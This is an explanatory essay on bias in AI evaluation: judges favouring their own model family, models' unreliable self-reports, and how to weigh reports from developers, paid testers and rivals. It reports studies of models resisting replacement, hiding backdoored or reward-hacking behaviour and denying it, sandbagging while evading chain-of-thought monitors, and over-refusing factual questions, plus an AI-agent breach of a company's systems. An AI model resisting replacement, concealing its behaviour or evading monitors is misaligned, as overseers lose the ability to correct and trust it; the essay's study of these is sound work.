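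Goel and colleagues then had nine judges mark answers from other models without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after adjusting for accuracy. Shared mistakes could explain this without favoritism, since a judge that makes the same mistake as a candidate will mark it as correct. Either way, a judge from an unrelated family isn't necessarily neutral. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve.

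### Dropping, balancing or subtracting

The choice of judges can change which candidate wins. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, a panel with one judge related to one of the candidates reached a different outcome from a balanced panel of all four families 18.5% of the time. Some of those differences had causes other than family preference. The Gemma judge alone disagreed with the balanced panel 58.3% of the time, largely because it tended to choose whichever answer came first.

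To compare the remedies, suppose each judge adds a fixed amount to its own family's answer whenever a comparison includes one, and is otherwise neutral. The lifts then overstate these amounts, because the other judges mark a candidate down when they compare it with their own relatives. The lifts in the table correspond to additions of about 0.069 for Gemma, 0.060 for Qwen and Yi, and 0.013 for Llama.

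*Balancing* keeps all four judges. When Qwen is compared with Yi, the two related judges' biases are equal and opposite, so they cancel out. When Gemma is compared with Llama, the biases don't fully cancel, but averaging over four judges leaves Gemma's score only 0.014 too high.

Dropping the related judges removes two of the four from every comparison, but it loses less than half the information because judges tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of judges from seven families. By a standard formula, *n* judges with correlation φ are worth *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)φ) independent ones, so four judges are worth 1.84 independent votes at that correlation and two are worth 1.44. In a long evaluation, dropping both judges may be better than balancing them imperfectly, because random errors average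 out and a leftover bias doesn't. When the biases are equal, dropping only one judge is a mistake because nothing offsets the other's bias. Without the Qwen judge, for example, the Yi judge's bias leaves Qwen 0.020 too low. *K-Bench* recommends either excluding contestants from the panel or adding enough neutral judges to outvote them.

Subtracting the bias from a judge's scores makes it possible to keep every judge, and Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend it when reference scores are available. In the four-family example, the correct adjustment lowers the Qwen judge's support for Qwen by 0.060, to 0.560. Subtracting the whole lift of 0.076 would give 0.544, which is too low because it is the average of three judges who each favor one of Qwen's rivals. In tests by Li and colleagues on judgments that people had also made, a correction based on a separate set of examples cut a measure of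 bias toward students from 17.8 to 7.3. With a warning in the judge's prompt instead, the measure was 18.3.

As with the hospital's clinicians, a bias measured on one task may not carry over to another. Ansari and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol favored its own work by 2.94 positions on single questions, but by an average of only 0.89 on conversations with simulated patients. Applying the correction from the questions to the conversations would have replaced that 0.89-position advantage with an average penalty of about two positions. Even an accurate correction doesn't show which verdicts were wrong, so it is little help in choosing between two particular answers.

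### Biases that all the judges share

None of these remedies works on a bias that all the judges share. If all four judges gave Qwen five undeserved points, *b* for Qwen would rise and every lift would stay the same, so the calculation would count the five points as quality. The same would happen if every clinician worked for A's maker.

In Kohli's experiment, nine AI judges classified how pairs of sentences were related, and the correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. By the formula above, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar judges could be equivalent to more than 2.6. Methods that give better judges more weight, including Dawid and Skene's, recovered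 at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even with access to the right answers. The judges were older models, but newer panels may be no better if mistakes do become more alike as models improve.

The medical judges may share a bias toward longer answers. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, a larger difference than the average effect of self-preference. Longer answers may deserve better ranks, because they can include more of what a physician needs. Comparing the judges with one another can't show whether they do, and physicians have not yet finished reviewing the answers.

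Human judgments are expensive, so a developer will usually have them for only a small share of the answers. Spiliopoulou and colleagues advise using these judgments to estimate a judge's error separately for answers from its own model family and for all other answers. If nearly all the human-checked answers come from unrelated models, the correction will miss the judge's favoritism toward its own family.

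## How far can a model's assessment of itself be used?

A buyer can also ask a model about itself. The hospital might ask assistant A whether it is accurate enough to draft medication notes, or whether a newer assistant should replace it. The second question is like asking an employee whether her own job should be abolished. The hospital needs to know whether A's answers change when they could affect whether it uses A. It doesn't need to settle the open question of whether a model has interests in any deeper sense.

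### What a model may know, and what may bias its report

Training can leave a model with behaviors that its outputs rarely show. A developer might fine-tune a model (train it further on a narrower set of examples) and accidentally teach it to flatter users. An attacker might plant a *backdoor*, a harmful behavior that appears only after a particular trigger. A tester who never uses the trigger won't see the behavior, but it is in the model's weights, so in principle the model could describe it. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models have some access to such behaviors, and also that their self-reports are often unreliable.

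Some of that unreliability may be bias. Raters can reward a model's description of itself for sounding careful and helpful without checking whether it is true. A prompt can give the model a role with a stake in the answer. Some theorists also expect a capable system with almost any goal to resist shutdown or modification, since it can't pursue the goal after being shut down. Migliarini and colleagues point out that asking a model whether it wants to survive is a poor test of this, because training teaches models to deny it.

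### Swapping the roles

Their own test, which put each upgrade decision to a model once as the system in service and once as its proposed replacement, looks for inconsistency instead. Each of the 1,000 scenarios gave both systems' scores on three to five benchmarks. The replacement's average lead was between zero and five percentage points, and in about half of the scenarios it was under two. The two answers can combine in four ways:

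| | As the replacement: keep the old system | As the replacement: install the new one |
|---|---|---|
| **As the incumbent: keep the old system** | Consistent | Self-preservation |
| **As the incumbent: install the new one** | Self-deprecation | Consistent |

The *Self-Preservation Rate* is the share of scenarios that fall in the top right cell. It was 20.3% for GPT-5.1 and 61.3% for the next version, GPT-5.2. If a hospital had measured GPT-5.1's bias and applied the same correction to GPT-5.2, the correction would have been far off.

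This test works even if nobody knows whether a two-point improvement justifies an upgrade. The right answer is the same in both versions of the scenario, so it cancels out, much as the quality of an answer canceled out when several judges scored it. The remaining difference is the effect of the role, plus noise.

A model that tossed a coin for every answer would have a Self-Preservation Rate of 25% without favoring itself. But its answers would fall in the self-deprecation cell just as often, so subtracting that cell's share from the rate removes the noise. The result equals the share of scenarios in which the model keeps the old system when assigned the role of incumbent, minus the share in which it does so when assigned the role of replacement. Migliarini and colleagues describe self-deprecation as extremely rare, so coin-tossing can't explain the high rates.

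Suppose the hospital runs the same 100 decisions past assistant A in each role, and A keeps the old system 70 times as the incumbent and 30 times as the replacement. A's role then changed at least 40 of the decisions. This doesn't tell the hospital how many of the upgrades were worthwhile. The right number of times to keep the old system could be 30, 70, or some other number, because A has a stake in both roles and either could distort its answer.

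To find out which role was responsible, Migliarini and colleagues added a neutral version, in which the model compares two other systems. The replacement's recommendations consistently tracked the neutral ones. In the models with the highest rates, the incumbent's recommendations agreed with the neutral ones weakly or not at all, so those models mostly resisted being replaced and did little to oversell themselves as replacements. When the gap between the two systems was small, however, gpt-oss-20b also mostly recommended keeping the old system in the neutral version. Switching costs money and can go wrong, so an incumbent that argues against a tiny improvement may be right.

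The models' answers also contradicted each other most at those small gaps. Answers given as the incumbent cited switching costs and operational risks that the scenario hadn't mentioned, while answers given as the replacement described the same costs as negligible. These reversals became less common as the new system's lead grew. A model's stake therefore seems to matter most when the two systems are closely matched, which is also when a buyer is most likely to ask for advice.

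Longer reasoning lowered the rate from 69.8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 37.9% at the highest for gpt-oss-20b, and from 85.6% without reasoning to 41.6% with it for Qwen3-8B. Part of the improvement may come from models detecting that they are being tested, since some of the longer reasoning included remarks about this. In that case, the rate would understate the bias in ordinary use.

### Does role-play explain the result?

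A model told in its prompt that it is one of two rival systems might argue for that system because it is playing a role, without having any disposition of its own to avoid being replaced.

The experiments with different prompts don't rule this out. The version of Qwen3-30B that doesn't reason at length had a rate of 76.6%. Describing the new system as a fine-tuned version of the old one lowered the rate to 67.9%, and an instruction to put the company's interests first lowered it to 48.3%. A direct instruction to accept replacement still left it at 32.1%. Migliarini and colleagues take the last figure as a sign that the bias is more than a failure to follow instructions. But an actor told both to play the incumbent and to give way might also follow the first instruction a third of the time. The researchers acknowledge that the rate measures a model's choices and not the reasons for them.

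A more realistic test used the models' real names and published benchmark scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted Gemini 3 Pro as its replacement in 89% of trials but Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%, though both had stronger scores than its own. This could be a preference for its own model family or a fair guess that staying with one supplier causes less disruption.

The cause of the bias matters little to a reader interpreting one recommendation, who has to discount a biased answer by the same amount either way. It matters more for choosing a remedy. If the bias comes from the assigned role, the hospital can remove it by describing the two systems as X and Y and not mentioning that X is the model answering the question. It doesn't have this option with a clinician, who knows who employs her. A bias built in by training might remain even then, especially if the model could recognize itself from the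 scores.

A model can have a low Self-Preservation Rate without judging well, because a model that always gives way is as consistent as one that weighs the evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate of the 23 models, at 3.5%, but in the test with real names it agreed to be replaced by nearly every challenger (in 51% to 100% of trials), including some with lower published scores than its own. Migliarini and colleagues advise developers not to train models to lower the rate, because that could hide the behavior without changing its cause.

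### Do self-descriptions match behavior?

A role swap works for a choice between two systems. If the hospital asks A how cautious or accurate it is, there is no opposite role to swap into, so the hospital has to compare A's answer with what A does.

Contreras (2026) made that comparison in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. Earlier studies gave models personality questionnaires written for people, which may not describe how models differ. Contreras wrote 300 items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, and put each item to 25 models 30 times. The answers grouped into five traits. The models then answered ordinary requests, and 151 people and three AI judges rated the responses for the same traits. The table gives the correlations across models, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

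| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and AI judges | People and AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

Because the human ratings were noisy, even a perfect self-report would have reached only 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the trait. Most of the figures in the first column are far below that. Guardedness is the most informative trait because people rated it most reliably. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Self-reports matched people's ratings best on verbosity, although those self-reports barely predicted how many words the models wrote.

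Each model answered much the same way every time, so a developer who checked only for consistency would have found nothing wrong. Checking self-reports against AI judges' ratings could also mislead. On responsiveness (roughly, being a good assistant), self-reports matched the judges' ratings significantly better than they matched people's. This result is only suggestive, because it comes from 25 models and a single uncorrected test, but it is a reason to check against people's ratings too.

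The results were even worse in a second study, *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026), which gave 12 models three facts about an invented user and asked for texts such as a dating profile or a description of the user's apartment. Each model then classified every claim about the user in its own text as supported or unsupported. An outside judge, Claude Opus 4.7, also classified the claims, and agreed with a human annotator on 95% of a sample of 400. The judge classified between 35% and 49% of each model's claims as unsupported.

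Models that reported fewer unsupported claims tended to have more of them, with a rank correlation of −0.60. Qwen3-8B reported the fewest, at 13%, and had the most, at 48.7%. Kimi K2.5 reported 58.2% and had 43.1%. The correlation is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.90 to +0.06. Much of the pattern depends on Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, the two models that reported the least. Without them, the published figures give a correlation of −0.33 across the remaining ten, which could easily be chance. The safer conclusion is that a model's count of its own unsupported claims shows little about how it compares with other models.

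The self-audit was more useful for comparing texts from the same model. Sun and colleagues split each model's 900 texts into those with more unsupported claims than its median and those with fewer. Given one text from each group, the self-audit identified the worse one 58% to 83% of the time, depending on the model, and more than 75% of the time for nine of the 12 models. Guessing would give 50%. The models seem to differ in how strictly they judge, so a developer with outside checks on some of a model's work can estimate that model's offset, which is about +36 points for Qwen3-8B and −15 for Kimi K2.5. The developer can then use the self-audit to decide which of the remaining texts to check first.

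### Predicting behavior and helping an auditor

Models also mispredict their own behavior. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, gave GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a math problem and an edited version that contained a short misleading statement. Both models predicted that the edit wouldn't change their answer, but it changed GPT-5.5's answer in nine of ten trials and Gemini's in all ten.

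If models had special access to their own workings, each should predict its own behavior better than another model could. Zeng and colleagues found no consistent advantage in self-prediction. After training on such prediction questions, a Qwen model sometimes predicted a Llama model's behavior better than the Llama model did, though the advantage did appear in another pairing. A capable outside model may therefore predict a model's everyday behavior as well as the model itself does, without having a stake in the assessment.

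They also gave models' self-reports to an *auditor*, another AI model that tries to provoke bad behavior. The auditor got some useful ideas from the reports, but the effects were small and depended on the setting. In one scenario, a fine-tuned model had described the kinds of pressure it thought it would give in to. When the auditor applied them, the model's behavior scored 9 for how concerning it was, up from 2. The original model's self-report made no difference in the same scenario. An attacker could use an accurate report in the same way, which is a reason for the hospital to keep A's account of its own weaknesses confidential.

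In another experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 revised the instructions for an AI judge whose scores didn't match people's. For all six untrained judges, its revisions worked better when it saw the judge's past scores than when it read the judge's explanation of its decisions, because the explanations described conflicts in the instructions that weren't causing the errors. Training the three open-weight judges on questions about their own behavior made their explanations more useful than their past scores, at least with the best of 13 training recipes for each judge.

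### Rewarding the admission separately

A stake tag would be the same on every self-assessment, since the model is always reporting on itself. Developers can instead change what the model gains from its report.

Suppose a model has cheated on a coding task and then has to describe how it did the work. If a single reward covers both the code and the description, admitting the cheating might earn 0 and hiding it 1, so training teaches the model to hide it. The developer could instead set the reward for the code before reading the description, then give a separate reward of 1 for a description the grader judges accurate. The model already has 1 for the code. An admission or a successful denial brings the total to 2, but a denial that the grader catches leaves it at 1. Even if the grader catches only one denial in ten, denying earns 1.9 on average and admitting earns 2.

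This resembles the experiment in which disclosure improved advice once advisors could give up their conflict of interest, but it doesn't remove the reward for cheating. If the developer later uses the admissions to penalize cheating in training, the model again has a reason not to admit it, unless the developer keeps the two kinds of reward separate throughout.

*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers at OpenAI have trained models in roughly this way, to write a confession after the main answer. The confessions missed little of the misbehavior. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes a related method that taught GPT-4.1 to admit factual mistakes when questioned. The trained model also tended to confess to hidden objectives that the researchers had given it, even though its instructions pressed it to conceal them.

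Dietz and colleagues separate answering from reviewing more completely. They train an "honest persona" in a small set of extra weights that are off while the model answers and are switched on afterward to review the answer, so training the reviewer can't change the model's ordinary behavior. They tested the persona on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit invented quirks in a reward model and to deny doing so.

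| Reviewer | Bad responses caught | Good responses cleared |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, without the persona | 0% | 100% |
| The original Llama 3.3-70B, as an outsider | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The model with its honest persona | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The outsider had no training as a reviewer, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the persona's lead comes from inside knowledge. Some of it probably does, because the persona often named the invented quirks in its written reviews, though its training examples hadn't contained them.

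Half of the responses in this test were bad, which makes the flags look more dependable than they would be in practice. If only 100 of 10,000 responses were bad, the persona would flag about 97 of them along with 465 good ones, so only about one flag in six would be right. The flags would still be very useful for choosing which responses a person should read.

Shenoy and colleagues trained an add-on of this kind to work on many models. They planted known behaviors in hundreds of copies of one model, then trained a single set of extra weights to make each copy describe its own. They tested the add-on on *AuditBench* (2026), a set of 56 models that rarely disclose their hidden behaviors because their developers trained them not to. An AI investigator identified the hidden behavior 59% of the time with the add-on and 53% with the next-best tool. In a test on a model with 52 hidden behaviors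 serving one goal, the model disclosed 16 of them with the add-on and two without it, but it never disclosed the goal.

A model that has learned to confess may also confess to things it doesn't do. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) tested the same kind of add-on with other models. In the settings where the add-on almost never found the true behavior, it described a false one more than 95% of the time. An investigator should therefore treat each confession as a lead and try to reproduce the behavior.

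### Models' own accounts in system cards

Developers now publish some of these accounts in *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models. A developer has its own stake in what its card contains. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on *model welfare*, the question of whether a model's circumstances could be good or bad for it. The section combines self-reports and automated interviews with "emotion probes", a measure that doesn't depend on the model's answers. According to *Section 5*, an online summary of that part of the card, 83% of the interviews included a warning from the model that training might have made its self-reports unreliable.

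Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 followed in July. *Claude Opus 5*, by the blogger thezvi, relays Anthropic's finding that the model called its own reports unreliable 97% of the time, saying it can't introspect. This warning is a fair description of the evidence, but it comes with nearly every report, so it can't help a reader decide which ones to doubt. It is also a self-report, and training may have shaped it as much as the statements it qualifies.

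Anthropic has also tested whether Claude models score a transcript higher when told that Claude wrote it. The test resembles a role swap because only the stated author changes. For Mythos Preview, the difference was under 0.2 points out of 10, according to *Section 4b* of the same summary.

In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the most important account of this kind is the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI monitors this text for signs of misbehavior. A model normally writes it to work through a task, not to persuade anyone, so it should be less biased than an answer to a direct question. But OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform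 without being detected. OpenAI calls for auditing methods that don't depend on the chain of thought. In a later update, it cautioned that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable.

A model's reports of its own faults are still worth following up. If assistant A reports that it sometimes confuses two drugs with similar names, a pharmacist can test that in an afternoon. But the hospital still needs a clinician to read A's medication notes, even if A reports that they are safe.

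## How should reports from developers, paid testers and rivals be read?

The hospital's file on assistant A is likely to contain reports as well as ratings. These might include the maker's account of its own safety tests, an outside tester's findings, and perhaps a comparison by the maker of B. Bias is harder to correct in reports than in votes. A clinician who votes chooses between two documents that somebody else picked, and a clinician without a stake can judge the same pair. The writer of a report decides which tests to run, how serious a failure is, and whether to disclose it. Usually no disinterested person has run the same tests, so the hospital can't estimate the bias by comparison.

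A report by someone with a stake in the result can therefore mislead even if every statement in it is true. A's maker could test appointment letters but not medication notes, call a wrong dose in one note out of fifty "rare", or leave its worst result unpublished.

### Choosing the question and grading the answer

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, gives a well-documented example in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could take over AI research from people. Most of the company's automated tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's most important question was whether the model, with modestly better tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

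The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so 16 people who each put the chance at 45% would have produced the same result as 16 who put it at 1%. Staff could see from the survey's title and opening line that its purpose was to help rule a safety threshold in or out, and a heading above the key question mentioned capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Even so, five people initially chose something other than the lowest answer. Anthropic messaged those five, then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly said so. METR expected the company to correct that statement.

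METR saw only summaries of these follow-ups and had no reason to think that anyone had applied strong pressure. But Anthropic rechecked only the worrying answers, so their number could fall but not rise, even if employees had misread the question equally often in both directions. METR agreed that the risk was very low, largely because of outside evidence, such as months of public use without credible reports of the model automating research in a dangerous field. Readers could have learned from a "written by Anthropic" tag which way the report might lean. To find most of these flaws, they would have needed the questionnaire, which METR had but the public didn't.

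### Results that never appear

Suppose a safety test gives A a score that varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 5 points around a true value of 70. If the maker runs the test once and publishes the result, the published score averages 70. If it runs the test five times and publishes the best result, the average is about 76, and with 20 runs it is about 79. All these scores are genuine and have the same tag, "produced by the maker of A", so a reader who doesn't know the number of runs can't work out how much to subtract.

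In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) report a similar problem on Arena, then called Chatbot Arena. They found that Meta tested 27 private variants there before releasing Llama 4, and that some developers could withdraw scores they didn't like. If 27 variants were equally good, the highest score among them would be about two standard deviations too high on average. But real variants differ in quality, and a developer that finds the best one and releases it hasn't misled anybody. New votes on the released model also dilute any luck in its early score. Neither point applies if the developer releases a different model. The Llama 4 Maverick model that reached second place in April 2025 was an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the version people could download ranked far lower.

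Arena disputed the paper's findings. Several of the paper's researchers worked at Cohere, a developer with its own models on the leaderboard, so their report should also be labeled as coming from an interested party.

In medicine, researchers have been able to count the missing results. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared journal articles with US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) files on 74 trials that companies had registered with the agency. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a way that made them look positive, and three were published as not positive. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) appeared favorable, while the FDA considered only 51% of all the registered trials positive.

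Labeling all 51 articles "funded by the manufacturer" would not have revealed the 23 unpublished trials or their results. Turner and colleagues could find those trials only because the companies had registered them before knowing the results. An AI developer could similarly give an outside body a list of its planned safety tests.

### How much difference does sponsorship make?

The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 earlier papers on drug and device research. Company-sponsored studies reported favorable results 1.27 times as often as other studies (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and favorable conclusions 1.34 times as often. The sponsored studies did about as well on standard checks of method, and better on keeping patients and doctors unaware of who got which treatment, so a reader who judged them only by those checks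 would have missed the source of the difference.

A reader can't work out from this ratio alone how much to discount one sponsored trial. Suppose half of all treatments work, and independent trials give favorable results for 80% of the treatments that work and 20% of those that don't. Independent trials are then favorable half of the time, and a favorable result means an 80% chance that the treatment works. Sponsored trials are favorable 1.27 times as often, or 63.5% of the time.

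If all the extra successes come from treatments that don't work, a treatment with a favorable sponsored trial has only a 63% chance of working. But companies may also be good at picking treatments worth testing. If that explains the whole difference, 72.5% of the treatments they test work, and the chance after a favorable trial is 91%, so readers should trust a favorable sponsored trial more than a favorable independent one. Because the same ratio fits both explanations, nobody could tell the physicians in Kesselheim's experiment how much less they should have trusted industry-funded trials.

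Sponsors may also influence which questions researchers study. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) checked 295 papers in Science, Nature, PNAS and related journals for authors who had worked for, collaborated with or received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft within the period covered by each journal's disclosure rules. They found such ties in 49% of the papers, but only 20% of the papers revealed any tie to industry. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had such a tie.

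Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that papers with industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on platform dynamics. Even if all the misinformation papers were correct, the public would still learn less about the platforms' part in causing harm. They can't say whether the companies changed what researchers studied or supported researchers who were already interested in suitable topics. They compared topics, not findings, so their result doesn't show that the tied papers were more favorable to the companies.

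The 49% figure is probably too low. For journal editors, the researchers could also check CVs, and the public records used for everyone else showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. After adding editors and reviewers, they estimate that about 80% of the papers had a tie to industry in their production or evaluation. That estimate is rougher because it relies partly on 82 reviewers who had agreed to be named.

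### What the tag should record

For a rating, the hospital could manage with a tag giving the rater's employer and what the employer gains. A report needs more fields.

| Field | What to record | What it tells the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid | Fees, grants, free computing, and who owns the results | Whose interests may have shaped the work |
| What a finding earns | What the source gains or loses from a good, bad or empty result | Which way the report may lean, and how strongly |
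| Access | Models, data, staff and time, and what the developer refused | How much a failure to find problems is worth |
| Who could edit or veto | The right itself, and whether anyone used it | Whether passages or whole reports may be missing |
| What was tested but left out | Number of runs and variants; tests dropped or withheld | How far luck and selection may have improved the result |

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, shows why the first field isn't enough. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved under 2%. Epoch did not disclose until then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, because its contract had prevented it. OpenAI also owned the problems and had most of the solutions, though it had agreed verbally not to train on them.

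Payment gave Epoch a reason to please OpenAI, but access to the solutions suggests how a mathematics problem could favor o3, since a model trained on them can repeat them. When Epoch tested the public release of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10% of the problems. The gap between that score and OpenAI's December result doesn't show that OpenAI broke the agreement. The public o3 differed from the December model, OpenAI may have let its model compute for longer, and Epoch had changed the set of problems. A full tag in December would have given readers a reason to wait for a test on problems OpenAI hadn't seen.

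A blank in the last field could mean that nobody ran the test or that somebody hid the result, so the two cases need different entries. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, mark a category "N/A" when no suitable test exists, so that readers don't mistake a missing measurement for a failure. They also ask evaluators to report negative results. The hospital would also need an entry for "tested and withheld".

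Current documentation practices make it hard to interpret a missing result. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined model cards, the documents that accompany downloadable models, for the 500 most-downloaded models on the website Hugging Face. About three quarters included specific information on safety. The amount depended more on the developer than on how many people used the model, and many cards warned of harmful output without describing any test. If a developer habitually writes short cards, readers can infer little about a model from a missing result.

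### METR's reports on Anthropic

METR publishes enough about the terms of its work for a reader to fill in most of the tag. METR says that donations fund it and that AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. The terms of its work with Anthropic varied during 2026. For a September summary on Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) worked unpaid and wrote the first draft, which Anthropic could edit. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report to work from for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive internal data. METR staff spent more than eleven weeks on that assessment and took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving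 Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could see | Anthropic's rights over the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the February risk report | The report, a private supplement and written answers | Redact or veto | No redactions |
| Summary on Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview, ten working days with the model | Edit | METR approved the final text |
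| Misalignment review, October | The internal risk report | Redact or veto | Minor changes after Anthropic's comments; no redactions |
| Research-speed assessment, November | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

A company's right to veto a review matters even when the company doesn't use it, because readers who see only the published reviews can't tell whether others were blocked. In the February case, Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so if Anthropic had vetoed publication, readers could have seen that the review was missing.

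In November the main difficulty was redaction. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The benchmark data it could publish showed a 1.9-fold speedup, but Bot Mutiny notes that other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR had also seen evidence that was not available to readers. Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers", and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

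That table is a good example of how to fill in the tag's last field when the evidence has to stay secret. Readers know that something is missing and who removed it, but not which conclusion it supports. They can't infer that from the company's stated reason, because competitors would most like to read about whatever makes research faster, so even purely commercial redactions could remove more evidence of acceleration than evidence against it. METR also found that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore depend on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it in a passage quoted in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

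On the same day, METR published a review of one part of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

They had also read the private version of the August report. According to Brinsa, the public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two", though both are true of 1.97. Someone who read only the public version might have suspected that Anthropic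 had chosen the more reassuring description, but could not have known how close the estimate was to two.

METR has interests of its own. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers "No", partly because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the independence rules for accountants. A field that recorded only payments would miss all of this. But METR may also have an incentive to publish alarming reports, since donors who worry about AI risk might give more after reading one.

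Gyges makes a good case that METR has little power over Anthropic. The case that METR is biased toward Anthropic is weaker, because METR called the evidence in the February report inadequate and disagreed with the August report about the threshold, and it had reason to expect that neither finding would please the company. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) describes a problem that would remain even if METR were perfectly disinterested. Methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI are so immature that companies rarely make claims an auditor could simply verify. If evaluators offer their overall judgment without the evidence, other researchers can't find the mistakes in it, and nobody can build a safety standard on it.

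### When a critic gains from bad news

An outside tester often has the opposite interest from the developer. In October 2026 the startup Cathedral reported that its AI agents had entered some of Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours (Abdullahi, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, 2026). Cathedral sells AI security tools to companies and the US government, so it benefits if customers find the result frightening, while Anthropic benefits if the customers who trust it with their data are not alarmed.

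The two companies disagreed mostly about severity. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account based on The Washington Post's reporting, gives both positions. Cathedral said the defenses around American technology were seriously mismatched to new forms of attack. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the significance for national security, had not fully followed the bug bounty program's rules, and had not disclosed everything it did. Cathedral maintained that it had kept its data access to a minimum.

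Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral's researchers had reached limited parts of its sales, human resources and IT systems. Readers can rely on this because the company would have preferred to deny it. Anthropic also stated that the researchers had not reached model weights or customers' conversations with its models. That statement serves Anthropic's interest, but Cathedral had good reason to mention such access if it had gained it, and it reported reaching meeting records, pay details and internal chats.

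Neither company's severity rating deserves the same confidence. The Washington Post asked Alex Stamos, a security executive, to review the findings. He considered the problem significant and thought Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better, but acknowledged that many companies face the same difficulty. His opinion should also be labeled with his interest, because he works for Cognition, whose coding agent competes with Anthropic's. A hospital reading a red-team report could ask the tester to list what happened separately from how serious it was, then have someone with no link to either side rate the severity of each item.

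In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to run their own safety tests on each other's public models, and they published the results that August. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 was overall at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

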